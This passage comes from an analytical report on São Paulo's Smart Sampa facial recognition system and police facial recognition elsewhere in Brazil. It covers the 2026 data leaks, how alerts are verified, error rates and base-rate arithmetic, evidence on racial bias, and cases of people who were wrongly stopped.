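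Prodam has a commercial interest in its criticism, since it hopes to sell the result. Its product sheet advertises Smart Sampa as available to all other Brazilian cities, and the plan requires each city's version to support at least 40,000 cameras. Prodam would also select a private partner through a public call. For this, it would rely on a provision of the 2016 law on state companies that lets them choose a partner for a specific business opportunity without ordinary bidding, if they can justify why competition is not feasible. Other cities could therefore acquire facial recognition from a public company without holding an auction like São Paulo's. That may save them from a bad contract of their own, but any weakness in the shared software would affect all of them.

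Private partners' cameras come under separate rules. In July 2024 the city invited companies, consortia and utilities to connect their cameras to Smart Sampa (Prefeitura de São Paulo, 2024). Partners had to own the images and commit to protecting personal data, and the security department would decide which cameras to integrate. The city did not have to pay to install these cameras, but the partners became dependent on the security of its system.

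### The exposures of October and November 2026

On 20 October 2026 the city confirmed that restricted information from Smart Sampa had leaked. The news site UOL had found it in a public online repository, where it had been for 11 months. According to Jornal 24 Horas, the material included 181 usernames and passwords, data on more than 6,000 security agents and instructions for recreating the system's access screen on any computer or phone.

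UOL reported that the information gave access to live pictures from more than 58,000 cameras, while City Hall was giving a total of 50,000 that month. The network included 1,157 cameras in basic health clinics, 427 in municipal nursery schools and 396 in primary schools, as well as cameras in hospitals and mental health centres. To test the access, a reporter waved at four cameras in the city centre and appeared on screen.

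The logins also gave access to SentinelX's own platform, where a user could search for names, taxpayer numbers and number plates, and read police reports. An expert consulted by UOL found a more serious weakness in the connections that receive records of recognised faces and plates, because they did not properly check who was sending the records. An outsider could in principle have inserted a false record placing a person or a car somewhere they had never been. Mayor Ricardo Nunes said the system had not been misused, and UOL's findings do not show that intruders did any of this.

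The city denied that the platform had any security flaw. *Nunes defende Smart Sampa após vazamento e culpa agente da GCM* (Wentz, 2026) reported that the city blamed one municipal guard with authorised access, who it said had shared the data illegally. The city suspended the employee and, according to *Prefeitura de SP investiga vazamento de câmeras do Smart Sampa* (Grandi, 2026), tightened security. It also said the repository had not mentioned passwords, which contradicts UOL's account.

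A guard may well have published the material, but that would not excuse the system's weak security. Some passwords followed a pattern based on the agents' registration details, so an outsider could have guessed them. Users did not need a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, which would have made a stolen password much less useful. Smart Sampa introduced that check after UOL asked about it. A system with thousands of users will predictably have a dishonest or careless one, and good security limits the damage that person can do.

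It is also unclear when the city found out. The mayor said his administration had already been following the case, yet the repository came down only after the complaint. The supplier's duty to report leaks immediately would have helped little if neither the consortium nor the city noticed the repository for most of those 11 months. If either did notice, the repository was still left online.

Two weeks later, Antonelli (2026) reported a second breach in *Segunda brecha em um mês expõe 17 mil câmeras no Smart Sampa*, writing that 17,000 cameras belonging to partner companies had been accessible for five days without a password or any security check. Some showed the surroundings of public officials' homes. The city had counted 30,000 partner cameras in June, so the number exposed was more than half of that total.

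The cause of the second exposure is still disputed. *Nova falha no Smart Sampa expõe 17 mil câmeras* (Magalhães, 2026) repeated UOL's description of a flaw that allowed improper access, while the city denied that there were public links and called it a leak. If the links opened without a password, a partner company that had followed every privacy rule in the 2024 call could still have had its cameras exposed by a failure in Smart Sampa.

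The city opened an investigation into the second case on 3 November (Alves, *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos*, 2026). State prosecutors were already looking into the first (O Tempo, *MP vai investigar falha de segurança no Smart Sampa; entenda o caso*, 2026). The police had opened their own inquiry by 13 November (Jornal de Brasília, *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa*, 2026).

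According to Souza (2026), in *Smart Sampa*, the consortium could be fined R$58 million, about a tenth of the contract's value. The city first said that a single guard caused the leak and that the platform had no flaw. If that is right, it is hard to see which obligation the consortium broke. If the city imposes the fine, it will in effect accept that the supplier's security was part of the problem.

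## From camera alert to police station in São Paulo

In the year to 22 November 2025, São Paulo's municipal guard stopped 2,580 people because of a facial recognition alert. The civil police formally arrested 2,351 of them and released 211 after guards had taken them to a police station. Guards let the other 18 go in the street. The city government published these figures in two transparency reports, each covering six months. The first, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, also contains the guard's written procedure, approved on 20 May 2025, so readers can see how alerts are checked and which mistakes each check could stop.

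### The alert

Each photograph on Smart Sampa's watchlist has an identification number. When the software raises an alert, it uses that number to fetch details of the warrant from the BNMP, the national warrant database. These include the offence, the warrant's expiry date, and the wanted person's sex and place of birth.

The threshold filters out weak matches, but not outdated warrants or photographs filed under the wrong name. The city says some records contain two different pictures, a poor-quality picture, or a warrant with swapped names or incomplete data.

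The procedure sets the match threshold at 90 percent for wanted people and 80 percent for missing people, although the city gives 90 percent for both elsewhere in the same report. An operator who receives a missing-person alert must also search the records of wanted people and, if the name appears there, switch to the steps for fugitives. An 80 percent match could therefore send guards after a supposed fugitive, and the procedure does not make clear whether the operator must apply the 90 percent minimum first.

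### The operator's check

A guard in the control room, called the telecommunications operator, reviews each alert. According to the city, the operator checks that the warrant is active in the BNMP, compares the street image with the photograph on file and watches the video around the alert. If all three support the match, the operator sends a patrol. Otherwise the operator closes the alert.

The numbered instructions give more detail on checking the warrant than on checking the face. The operator must look the person up in the databases a second time and close the case if there is no valid warrant or if the data differ from those in the alert. For the face, the only instruction is a general one to "confirm" the alert. The procedure sets no criteria for comparing two faces and no minimum picture quality.

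The operator must inform a supervisor, the operations deputy, but does not have to wait for approval. The programme's data protection impact assessment, dated 10 March 2025 and annexed to the same report, lists a compulsory double check, with approval by trained and authorised staff, among the measures already in place against mistaken identity. If that means a check by a second person, the procedure approved ten weeks later does not require one.

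An attentive operator can catch a warrant that the database shows as expired, a mismatch of sex, or a face that is plainly different. Close lookalikes are harder to catch. By late 2025 the software was searching 172,000 photographs for the closest match, so the false alerts that reached operators were likely to involve faces that looked alike. Operators also cannot spot a warrant that is no longer valid if the BNMP still lists it as active. The city says its operators now check warrants only in the BNMP, not in other linked systems. That may remove contradictory records, but it also makes the result depend on a single database.

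The procedure pressures operators to act fast. Its first expected result is to dispatch every case as quickly as possible, and the first possible error it lists is slowness. The list of errors does not include sending a patrol after the wrong person, though a separate rule forbids unnecessary dispatches.

### The street check

The operator sends the nearest patrol and follows the person on any cameras along the way. The written procedure is for control room staff, so it gives little guidance on what guards should do when they arrive. If the guards cannot find the person, or find someone who does not match, the operator records this and closes the case.

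Otherwise the guards compare the person's face with the photograph and look at any documents. Under the city's rules, guards take the person to the station if they confirm the match or if they cannot establish the person's identity with certainty. The reasons the city gives for taking the wrong person to a station include that the person had no valid identity document or only a photocopy, that they were the twin or sibling of someone on the watchlist, and that the watchlist photograph was too poor for a visual comparison.

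Guards immediately released people who showed an original identity document with a photograph that disproved the match, a release order, or a court order cancelling the warrant. Few people whose warrant a court revoked months ago are likely to carry that order. Without it, guards who have identified them correctly must take them to the station, because the warrant's entry is still active.

### The police station

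The civil police then formally identify the person, using official systems and, if necessary, fingerprints. They can also check the court's case file, which is how officers discovered that some warrants that appeared active were no longer in force. In those cases, a judge had ordered the person's release, cancelled the warrant or acquitted them, or a pardon or other decision had ended the case. Only the civil police can decide whether to arrest or release the person.

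This is the strongest check in the process because it can catch both a mistaken face match and a warrant that is no longer valid. It is weaker when the court file is also wrong. For example, if a criminal gave somebody else's name, the warrant may name an innocent person, and fingerprints help only if police have the real offender's prints for comparison.

An arrested person goes before a judge, normally within 24 hours. In *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (2026), Marco Miguel, a columnist for the news site Metrópoles, describes the arrest of a man at a health clinic. Guards handcuffed him and put him in a patrol car, and City Hall celebrated the arrest on YouTube. His hearing took place only the next day. The transparency reports cover events only as far as the police station, so a mistake discovered at a hearing would still count as an arrest.

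### A year of stops

The table gives the results from the first report and from the second, by Prefeitura de São Paulo. The percentages are shares of all stops in the period.

| Outcome | 21 Nov 2024 to 21 May 2025 | 22 May to 22 Nov 2025 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1,246 | 1,334 | 2,580 |
| Arrests | 1,153 (92.5%) | 1,198 (89.8%) | 2,351 (91.1%) |
| Releases on the spot | 11 (0.9%) | 7 (0.5%) | 18 (0.7%) |
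| Releases at the station | 82 (6.6%) | 129 (9.7%) | 211 (8.2%) |
| of which stale warrants | 53 (4.3%) | 88 (6.6%) | 141 (5.5%) |
| of which record errors | 6 (0.5%) | 5 (0.4%) | 11 (0.4%) |
| of which face mismatches | 23 (1.8%) | 36 (2.7%) | 59 (2.3%) |

Press reports that put the error rate at over 8 percent appear to use the 211 releases at the station. That rate is a fair measure of how often guards took in someone the police had no reason to hold, but a poor measure of the software's accuracy, because two thirds of those people had outdated warrants and the system had apparently recognised them correctly.

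The city attributes 59 face mismatches to the recognition system, which is probably a slight undercount. Some of the 18 people whom guards released on the spot showed identity cards that disproved the match, so they were lookalikes too. If all 18 were lookalikes, the total would be 77, or 3.0 percent of stops. Guards may also have glanced at some people and let them walk on without asking for papers, and it is unclear whether the city counts these as stops.

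Supporters of Smart Sampa can reasonably say that the person stopped was the person on the watchlist in about 24 cases out of 25, if every arrest was of the right person. That figure reflects the combined accuracy of the software and its operators.

The second six months were worse than the first on most of these measures. Arrests rose by 45, while the number of people guards took to a station and then released rose by 47.

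The figures also show that the street check achieves little. Police or guards released 229 people in the two periods, but guards cleared only 18 of them in the street, about one in thirteen. In its second report, the city cites the small number of releases on the spot as evidence that the system is accurate and avoids unnecessary stops. But release on the spot is the mildest outcome for somebody stopped by mistake, and the 129 people released at the station in the same period count against the city's interpretation. The more worrying explanation is that guards rarely have the means or permission to resolve doubts on the spot.

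### "No one arrested" by mistake

In its two reports, the city counts 59 people whom guards took to a station after a mismatch. It also states in both that nobody was arrested because of a facial recognition error, and in the first it credits its procedures for this. The city uses "arrested" (*presa*) only for people whom the civil police formally arrest on a warrant, and it classes the others as "taken to the station and released".

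A person whom police release at the station does not go to jail or have to wait for a judge. But someone whom guards stop in the street and drive to a police station is not free to leave, and most people would call that a detention. Including cases caused by stale warrants and record errors, Smart Sampa led to at least 211 wrongful detentions in a year. The reports do not include how long people spent at the station or how many of them guards handcuffed.

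BSS's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026), an AFP story carried by Bangladesh's national news agency, describes Smart Sampa's successes as "marred by mistaken arrests". It conflicts with the city's account partly over this definition and partly over evidence. To show that no arrest followed from a recognition error, the city would have to know what happened to the 2,351 people after they were taken to the station, including whether a judge later released any of them because they were not the person named in the warrant. The city reports no such follow-up, so its claim amounts to saying that the civil police corrected every recognition error they noticed.

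### Why stale warrants are the largest group

Police took 141 people to a station because of outdated warrants, more than twice as many as they took because of face mismatches. Child support debts account for 71 of the 141, 27 in the first period and 44 in the second, probably because these orders change quickly. The grounds for the warrant end when the debtor pays, but cameras can still flag the person until the payment has gone through the family court and into the BNMP.

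The courts are mainly responsible for errors in the BNMP because, as the city stresses, it has no say over what they enter. But the city decides how to act on a database it knows is unreliable. Before facial recognition, an outdated entry might go unnoticed until the person next dealt with the police, but with cameras across the city, it can lead to a stop on any day.

The city says the person must be taken to the station so that the police can ask for the record to be corrected and have the name removed from the wanted list. This is a weak argument, because an officer can ask a court to correct a record without the person being present. The better justification is that guards in the street cannot tell an outdated warrant from a valid one, and would let real fugitives go if they accepted everyone's word.

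An earlier check would avoid part of this dilemma. The police found the errors by reading the case file, and staff could in principle read it before a patrol leaves, but the person may be gone in minutes. Checking the watchlist in advance would remove the time pressure, though staff would have to review a very large number of files. Child support cases are also confidential, so the courts would have to cooperate. A modest first step would be to review only the child support warrants, which caused half the problem.

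Neither report shows how many of the 141 entries the courts later corrected, or whether guards stopped anyone twice because of the same outdated warrant.

### Did the higher threshold work?

The city's main remedy for face mismatches was to raise the alert threshold from 90 to 92 percent at the start of February 2025, and it reported a significant fall in mismatches afterwards. A chart in the first report divides the period's 23 mismatches into 17 over about ten weeks and 6 over about sixteen, apparently before and after the change. The rate fell from about seven a month to fewer than two.

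A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the threshold may not be the only cause. The city also made the BNMP its only source for checking warrants and began reviewing a sample of cases. It gives no dates for either change. Operators may also have improved with practice. Fewer stops might explain part of the fall too, but the city does not give the number of stops before and after February.

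In the next six months, with the threshold at 92 percent throughout, guards took 36 people to a station because of a mismatch. That is about six a month, nearly the rate of the first ten weeks. Mismatches rose from 1.8 percent of stops in the first half-year to 2.7 percent in the second. Because the numbers are small, a gap of that size would appear about one time in seven even if the underlying rate had not changed. The rise from fewer than two mismatches a month to six is much harder to attribute to chance.

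The city attributes the increase to a longer watchlist and more cameras. This is plausible, and it also fits the earlier fall. The higher threshold may well have reduced mismatches before the growth of the system cancelled most of the gain. If so, an operator who doubles the watchlist has to raise the threshold again, accept more false alerts, or rely on people to catch them.

The city has not reported a further increase. At the start of the second report, it promises new measures aimed at eliminating mistaken stops and detentions, but the chapter on those measures covers only the new motorcycle and bus cameras, which do nothing to reduce mistaken identity.

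The benefit of the longer watchlist also looks small so far. The city says the expansion led directly to more arrests, but arrests through facial recognition rose by only 4 percent while the list more than doubled. Many of the added people may live far from São Paulo, and some of those who were easiest to find were probably already in custody. The higher threshold must also have ruled out some correct matches, and the city gives no estimate of how many.

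The city's documents were also inconsistent about which threshold was in force. The procedure approved in May 2025, more than three months after the change to 92 percent, still instructs operators to act at 90 percent and lists failing to notice that figure as a possible error. The city's first report gives 90 percent in its introduction and 92 percent near the end, while its second report includes the increase to 92 percent among the adjustments made to the procedure. The outdated instruction did little harm if the software blocked everything below 92 percent, but if operators had to apply the limit themselves, some may have continued to use the old one.

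Prodam, the city's technology company, is planning a new platform that should automatically discard any result below 90 percent, according to its *Relatório de Impacto à Proteção de Dados Pessoais*. Unless the platform's scores work on a different scale, this threshold would undo São Paulo's own correction.

### What the impact assessments cover

A data protection impact assessment sets out the risks of processing personal data and how an organisation will reduce them. The one for Smart Sampa has a signature line only for the Smart City consortium, which supplies the system. Under the LGPD, the assessment is the responsibility of the controller, the body that decides how and why to use the data. The Smart Sampa assessment names the city as controller, and the consortium as well where the two decide together. Even so, a supplier has an interest in finding that the risks of its own system are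 manageable, and the city could have had its own staff sign.

The assessment rates mistaken identity as a medium risk where the probability is medium and the impact high, and as a low risk where the impact is only medium. It cites existing controls and the frequency of earlier incidents as the basis for these ratings, but gives no frequencies. By then the city's own records apparently contained at least 17 mismatches. Prodam's version uses the same matrix and describes the probability of mistaken identity as high, then medium, then low, without giving a final rating.

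Both documents require images and biometric data to be deleted after 30 days unless a public body has requested them. This rule would cover the faces of most passers-by. The documents also call for regular tests of facial recognition's accuracy, which the consortium's assessment lists among the measures already applied. The statistics in the two transparency reports include no results from any such tests, or from the sample reviews that the city says it carries out.

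The only risk the consortium rated as high in its assessment was a security failure that would let outsiders reach personal data. Its remedy was "strong authentication", which it defined as a minimum password length. In its version of the assessment, Prodam instead recommended two-factor authentication, which Smart Sampa introduced only after its logins had leaked.

The city said in the first report that it was updating the assessment and would soon replace it, and it attached a new version to the second report.

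### The missing numbers

The reports only include data from the point when guards stop someone. They omit the number of faces scanned, the number of alerts and the number that operators dismissed. Without these, nobody outside the programme can calculate how often the software is wrong. If operators accepted every alert, 2,580 alerts led to 2,351 arrests, a rate of about 91 percent. If they dismissed nine out of ten, there were 25,800 alerts and only 9 percent led to an arrest. The table would be the same in both cases, but in the second the public would depend far more on the judgement of the guards at the screens.

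At the 2019 Micareta in Feira de Santana, only about one alert in fifty led police to serve a warrant. São Paulo's cameras, software and threshold are different, so its rate may be much better, but the city has not published it.

The city should easily be able to count dismissed alerts and the reasons for dismissing them, because the procedure requires operators to record a note each time they close an alert. They record it in a dispatch system called Sentinel X, so guards were already using SentinelX's platform months before the company joined the consortium. The city could also count the times a patrol arrived and found nobody. Counting the wanted people the cameras missed is harder, because nobody records a face that the software failed to match. For that, the city would need a test in which volunteers on a trial watchlist walk past the cameras.

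Prodam's plan for the new platform goes further than current practice. It calls for storing all alerts so that staff can review how operators made their decisions, and for publishing results after each six-monthly review. It does not specify whether these results would include false alerts.

The two existing reports also suggest a six-monthly schedule, with a third due after May 2026. On 21 October 2026, City Hall's website for the programme still listed only the first two. By then City Hall was claiming 3,629 captured fugitives. If that total counts the same kind of arrest as the reports do, nearly 1,300 arrests have taken place since the period covered by the second report, with no published figure for releases. At the mid-2025 rate, guards would have taken about 140 more people to a station, and the police would then have let them go.

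The website has a running tally called the *prisômetro*, or "prisonometer", with a physical version outside the monitoring centre. It has counters for captured fugitives, arrests in the act, missing people found and incidents involving vehicles, but none for people whom guards stopped by mistake.

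## How often the alerts are wrong, and for whom

The error rate of facial recognition on Brazilian streets remains unknown because the best published figures exclude alerts that operators discarded. Those figures show how often police stop the wrong person. This happened in about one in five stops in central Rio de Janeiro in 2024, and in 2 or 3 percent of stops in São Paulo. Some trials in 2019 had far worse results, and critics still repeat a claim that probably comes from one of them. The evidence on whether Black Brazilians suffer more of these errors is weaker, mainly because records of race are incomplete.

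### Why most alerts can be false

As the example in the first section showed, the share of alerts that are correct depends on the crowd as well as the software. A formula makes the relationship exact. Let N be the number of people who pass the cameras and W the number of them who are on the watchlist. The hit rate, h, is the share of those wanted people whom the system flags. The false alert rate, f, is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then:

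share of alerts that are correct = (W × h) ÷ (W × h + (N − W) × f)

Suppose a festival has a million visitors, 200 of whom are wanted by the police. If the system flags 80 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it produces 160 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 14 percent of alerts are correct. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the software makes the right decision about 99.9 percent of visitors.

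Even if the software flagged every wanted person, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 17 percent. Cutting the false alert rate to one in 10,000 instead would raise it to 62 percent. The number of wanted people matters just as much. If only 20 of the million visitors were wanted, fewer than 2 percent of alerts would be correct. At the door of a building where one visitor in ten is wanted, about 99 percent of the same software's alerts would be correct.

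Operators who check alerts carefully can lower the error rate before police stop anyone. If operators at the invented festival reject 90 percent of the false alerts and 5 percent of the correct ones, police stop about 100 wrong people and 152 right ones. The error rate is then 40 percent among stops, compared with 86 percent among alerts. Much of the Brazilian argument over accuracy comes from people confusing these two rates.

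### Bahia's festivals in 2019

A frequently cited example is the 2019 street festival in Feira de Santana, where cameras captured 1.3 million faces and the system raised 903 alerts. Brasil de Fato calculates that more than 96 percent of those alerts led to no police action. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives a success rate of 3.6 percent and links to the state security department as its source.

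Both percentages seem to come from adding the 18 warrants served to the 15 arrests. But police normally arrest a wanted person by serving a warrant, so the 15 arrests probably overlap with the 18 warrants. Without double counting, only 2 percent of alerts led police to serve a warrant.

The other 885 alerts were not necessarily false. Operators may have dismissed some after looking at the pictures, and patrols may have lost other people in the crowd. One person passing several cameras could have set off several alerts, and some alerts may have been based on outdated warrants. Each of these would reduce the number of false alerts, but nobody has published a breakdown.

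Even if all 885 were false, the software would have wrongly flagged only about one face in 1,500. That is close to the rate in the invented festival, and it shows how a low false alert rate can still leave a poor yield. The rate per person may have been higher, because the city has only about 600,000 people and many were probably counted more than once among the 1.3 million faces. The hit rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many wanted people attended.

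At Bahia's main Carnival that year, the system produced 152 "positive alerts", and police stopped and took in 32 people and arrested one of them, according to slides from the state security department on the Chamber of Deputies' website (SSP-BA, 2019). The arrest was a success, since the man was wanted for homicide and had dressed as a woman for Carnival. The slides don't explain why police took in the other 31. Outdated warrants could explain some of those cases, but taking in 32 people to make one arrest is a heavy burden on the public, whatever the cause.

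### Seven people out of eleven

Rio's military police tested facial recognition around the Maracanã stadium in 2019. According to Brasil de Fato, the CESeC report *Um Rio de câmeras com olhos seletivos* found that police had wrongly detained seven of the 11 people they held in the trial. That is 64 percent, but with so few people, the long-run rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 31 to 89 percent. Brasil de Fato's summary does not separate people the software mistook for somebody else from people with outdated warrants, so face-matching errors may not explain all seven wrongful detentions.

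In 2025, according to Rodrigues, the national mapping by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office made the much broader claim that more than half of Brazilian police stops prompted by facial recognition had led to mistaken identifications. News stories repeated the claim without giving the sample, place or period it covered. The Brasilians, a bilingual newspaper in New York, also omitted these details when it reported the claim in English.

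The Maracanã trial is the most likely source of the "more than half" figure. Seven out of 11 fits that description, and CESeC produced the earlier report and co-wrote the later one, but the link is still an inference. CESeC's list of 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025 cannot be the source, because it includes only errors and not the total number of stops needed to calculate a rate.

If the claim is based on the Maracanã, it describes one trial of one supplier's software while police were still learning to use it. It is a poor guide to São Paulo, where the city classed 59 of 2,580 stops in a year as face mismatches. Data from Rio's later system would give critics stronger evidence.

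### A year of alerts in central Rio

Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Reconhecimento Facial*, traced the outcomes of 1,312 alerts in the centre of Rio in 2024, 42 percent of the military police's 3,145 alerts that year. The four researchers are officers in the military police, which runs the system, so they had access to its records. They may also have had a reason to present the system favourably, which makes their unflattering figures more credible.

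| Outcome | Alerts | Share of alerts | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police did not find the person | 753 | 57.4% | |
| Arrest on a warrant | 248 | 18.9% | 49.5% |
| Stopped, no warrant found | 139 | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| Stopped, wrong person | 106 | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| System error or no image | 58 | 4.4% | |
| Stopped, released under election law | 8 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Total | 1,312 | 100% | 501 stops |

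The last group had active warrants, but Brazilian law forbids most arrests in the days around an election.

Police stopped the wrong person 106 times, or in 21 percent of stops. In another 139 cases, they apparently stopped the person the system had named but found no warrant. Ferreira and colleagues attribute these cases to inconsistent databases and note that the force cannot see warrants from other states. Together, the two groups make up 49 percent of stops. The claim that half of the stops in central Rio were mistakes is therefore nearly true if mistakes include bad records, but half is more than double the share of stops in which police had the wrong person.

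The police have given a lower figure than the study's 21.2 percent of stops. At a hearing in Rio's state assembly, Major Agdan Fernandes, who directs the technology at the police command centre, put false positives at 9 to 10 percent, Brasil de Fato reported. The news report applies that figure to stops, but it is close to the study's 8.1 percent of alerts. Either the major was giving the share of alerts, or the rest of the city had a much lower error rate than the city centre.

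Dividing false alerts by all alerts understates the error rate, because it counts the 753 people whom police never found as correct identifications, though nobody checked. If those alerts were wrong as often as the alerts that led to police stops, about 160 more would be false.

The study also has no outcome for alerts rejected by the analyst, who compares the two faces before alerting a patrol. The 1,312 alerts are probably only those that analysts approved, in which case the software's own share of false alerts was higher than any percentage in the table. Otherwise, analysts accepted practically every alert, which would be alarming.

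Ferreira and colleagues attribute false positives mainly to poor images. Some watchlist photographs were taken in poor light, and people in the street move, turn their heads or wear accessories. They also report that the force uses a similarity threshold of 77 percent, which the manufacturer considers very high. This threshold cannot be compared with São Paulo's 92 percent because each supplier's software has its own scale.

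São Paulo's system may not be seven or more times as accurate as Rio's, because the forces record mistakes differently. Rio's officers are supposed to release a wrongly identified person on the spot, and the database has a category for it. In São Paulo, guards who glance at someone and walk on may never record a stop. Some of the gap may still be real, since São Paulo's threshold might be stricter and its operators more selective.

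Ferreira and colleagues argue that immediate release cancels out any violation of rights. That goes too far, because the person has already had to prove their identity to armed police. Still, being released in the street is better than being taken to the station, so Rio's procedure seems preferable to São Paulo's on this point.

### What the records show about race

Brazil's official statistics use the categories white (*branca*), brown or mixed (*parda*) and black (*preta*), and researchers usually combine the last two as Black (*negra*). CESeC identified 184 arrests made through facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90 percent of those arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar.

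That share is high, but what it shows depends on how many of the 184 had a known race and who classified them. If researchers could establish race in only 40 cases, say from press photographs, the result would apply to those 40. Location also matters because Bahia pioneered police facial recognition in Brazil. About 80 percent of Bahia's residents are Black, so even a random selection of people there would be mostly Black.

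More importantly, the 90 percent figure counts arrests, and if police arrested the person named in the warrant, the software worked as intended. The figure is evidence about whom this kind of policing affects most, but it cannot show that the software misidentifies Black people more often.

Biometric Update cites a study by public defenders' groups in which four out of five unjust arrests involving facial recognition were of Black people. The article does not describe the sample, and the study was probably about photographic recognition, in which a victim or witness picks a suspect from police photographs. That practice has put innocent people in jail, but the mistakes come from human memory, so the statistic is not a reliable measure of software errors.

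São Paulo's data on race are more recent but incomplete. In the programme's first six months, the city government recorded 16.0 percent of those arrested as white, 18.5 percent as *parda* (mixed-race) and 6.6 percent as *preta* (Black). The warrants for the other 58.9 percent did not list race. That share fell to about 49 percent in the next six months.

Among people arrested in the first period whose race was recorded, 61 percent were Black, compared with about 43 percent of the city's residents. The share among everyone arrested could be as low as 25 percent, if all those without a recorded race were white, or as high as 84 percent, if they were all Black. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could easily be above or below the Black share of the city's residents.

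Filling in the missing race data would not show the race of people wrongly flagged, because the city takes race from the warrant, which describes the wanted person. The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO, 2025) cites an 80-year-old Black man whom the system mistook for a white suspect at a São Paulo health clinic. Data copied from the warrant would list him as white.

Rio's police may have the data to count how many Black people their system has wrongly flagged. When asked for that number at the assembly hearing, Major Fernandes said the force did not have the data because race is self-declared. But Ferreira and colleagues list *heteroatribuição* among the fields in the database that the system's managers gave them. In Brazil the word usually means a race or colour that someone else, such as an officer, assigns to a person. If officers filled in that field for the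 106 wrongly identified people, the force could count how many were recorded as Black.

### Software, watchlist and cameras

Black people could receive more false alerts than white people for three separate reasons, and the remedies differ.

The software may be worse at telling some faces apart. Its training photographs may include too few people from some groups, or cameras may capture darker skin badly in poor light. A better algorithm, better cameras or a higher threshold can reduce these errors.

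The second cause is the makeup of the watchlist. False matches mostly link people of the same sex and similar age and ancestry, so someone who shares these traits with many people on the list is more likely to be falsely matched. Of the people São Paulo arrested in the first six months, 94 percent were men. Men therefore probably trigger most of the false alerts, even if the software confuses women more often in any single comparison. If courts issue a disproportionate number of warrants against Black men, other Black men will be falsely flagged more often, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for them.

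The third is where the cameras stand, since people who pass more cameras face more comparisons. In 2022, Rio's police planned to start with cameras in the Jacarezinho favela, and critics quoted by Biometric Update compared the wider programme to earlier military occupations of mainly Black, low-income areas. But from late 2023, according to Brasil de Fato, the cameras went up along the seafront and expressways. That undermines the simple claim that the cameras are concentrated in poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods, although residents of poor neighbourhoods also use those roads and work near those beaches.

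The evidence from São Paulo is also mixed. The news agency AFP reports that most Smart Sampa arrests took place in outlying neighbourhoods, and that many of the people detained had migrated from poorer regions. But in the first six months, one police station in Brás/Belém, a busy commercial area near the centre, received 238 of the 1,153 people arrested. The station where people were taken only roughly indicates where they were stopped. The West Zone has the most cameras.

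The causes multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watchlist holds 7,000 Black men and 3,000 white men, and that the software confuses two men of the same group once in a million comparisons and never confuses men of different groups. A Black man who walks past a camera has a 0.7 percent chance of a false alert and a white man 0.3 percent, although the software is equally accurate for both. If the Black man passes twice as many cameras as the white man, his risk is almost five times as high. If the software is also five times as likely to confuse two Black men as two white men, his risk is about 23 times as high.

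A city could fix the algorithm in this example and still leave Black men with almost five times the risk. An unequal number of false alerts would also not prove that the algorithm is biased. To separate the causes, researchers would need to know the race of people wrongly flagged, the make-up of the watchlist and roughly who passes the cameras.

### Why laboratory tests do not settle it

The laboratory result quoted most often in Brazil comes from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female. It found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Brasil de Fato cites the study, as do Ferreira and colleagues. The finding was an important warning about unbalanced training data, but it does not measure how often police software mistakes one person for another.

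A more relevant claim, which Rodrigues quotes from the CESeC mapping, is that errors are ten to 100 times more common for Black, Indigenous and Asian people. The range matches tests published in 2019 by NIST, the US standards agency, which measured false matches between different people. The gaps varied widely between suppliers, and some of the best algorithms showed little difference between groups. NIST has since tested newer versions, so the 2019 range is a reason to ask for a supplier's current results by group, not an estimate for a Brazilian city in 2026.

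Rio's police use FindFace, made by the Russian company NTechLab. Ferreira and colleagues note that the company came first in NIST's test on police mugshots in 2021 and nineteenth in 2025, out of about 400 companies. Despite these high rankings, one in five stops in Rio was of the wrong person.

Street use differs from laboratory testing in more than picture quality. NIST can compare all algorithms at the same false match rate, but each police force sets its own threshold. If street lighting hides more detail in darker faces, a small laboratory gap in error rates between darker and lighter faces can grow outdoors. The operator is another source of error, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from groups they know less well. Laboratory tests also don't cover who is on the watchlist or where the cameras are.

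Laboratory results are still useful for choosing a supplier. An algorithm with large gaps between groups under good conditions will probably have them on a dark street too. A small gap in the laboratory is weaker evidence of a small gap in use, so a force would have to confirm it with its own cameras and threshold.

### The city's reply

Orlando Morando, São Paulo's municipal security secretary, rejects the charge of bias. "Smart Sampa has no prejudice", he told AFP, and "we do not arrest people based on colour". The city government argues that the justice system is responsible for the missing race data.

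Morando is right that the legal basis for each arrest is a warrant, not a person's appearance. But the main concern about the software is unequal error, which can occur without prejudice. A guard who treats every alert the same way will still stop more innocent Black people if the system produces more false alerts about them. Amarilis Costa, a lawyer who co-wrote a critical report on Smart Sampa, makes the more limited complaint that the missing data make it impossible to know whether the system discriminates.

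The city has a fair point about the warrants, but it doesn't need the courts to find out whom its own guards stop by mistake. It could ask each person released after a mismatch to state their race, and publish the totals. The 59 mismatches are already enough to be informative. If the share of Black people among them matched the city's population, about 25 would be Black, and a count of 35 or more would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. A count that high would not show which of the three causes was responsible, but it would give the city good reason to investigate.

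## People wrongly stopped, detained or jailed

The best documented mistakes of live facial recognition in Brazil range from a rough search at a football stadium to a night in custody. Some happened because the software picked out the wrong person, and others because the arrest warrant was out of date even though the software recognised the right person. Brazilians have also spent months or years in jail because a witness wrongly picked out their photograph, but that can happen without any matching software. One man wrongly arrested through São Paulo's Smart Sampa has won R$5,000 in compensation.

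### Two mistakes in Aracaju

*Do banco de dados ao banco dos réus* (Maia, 2026), a law thesis at the Federal University of Sergipe, collects cases from the press, including two from Aracaju, the state capital. At the city's Pré-Caju street festival in November 2023, police scanned the crowd with 27 cameras. The system matched Thaís Santos, a 31-year-old Black administrative assistant, with someone who had an outstanding warrant. Officers stopped her twice within two hours. She said that she had wet herself and that police had put her in the back of a van like a criminal.

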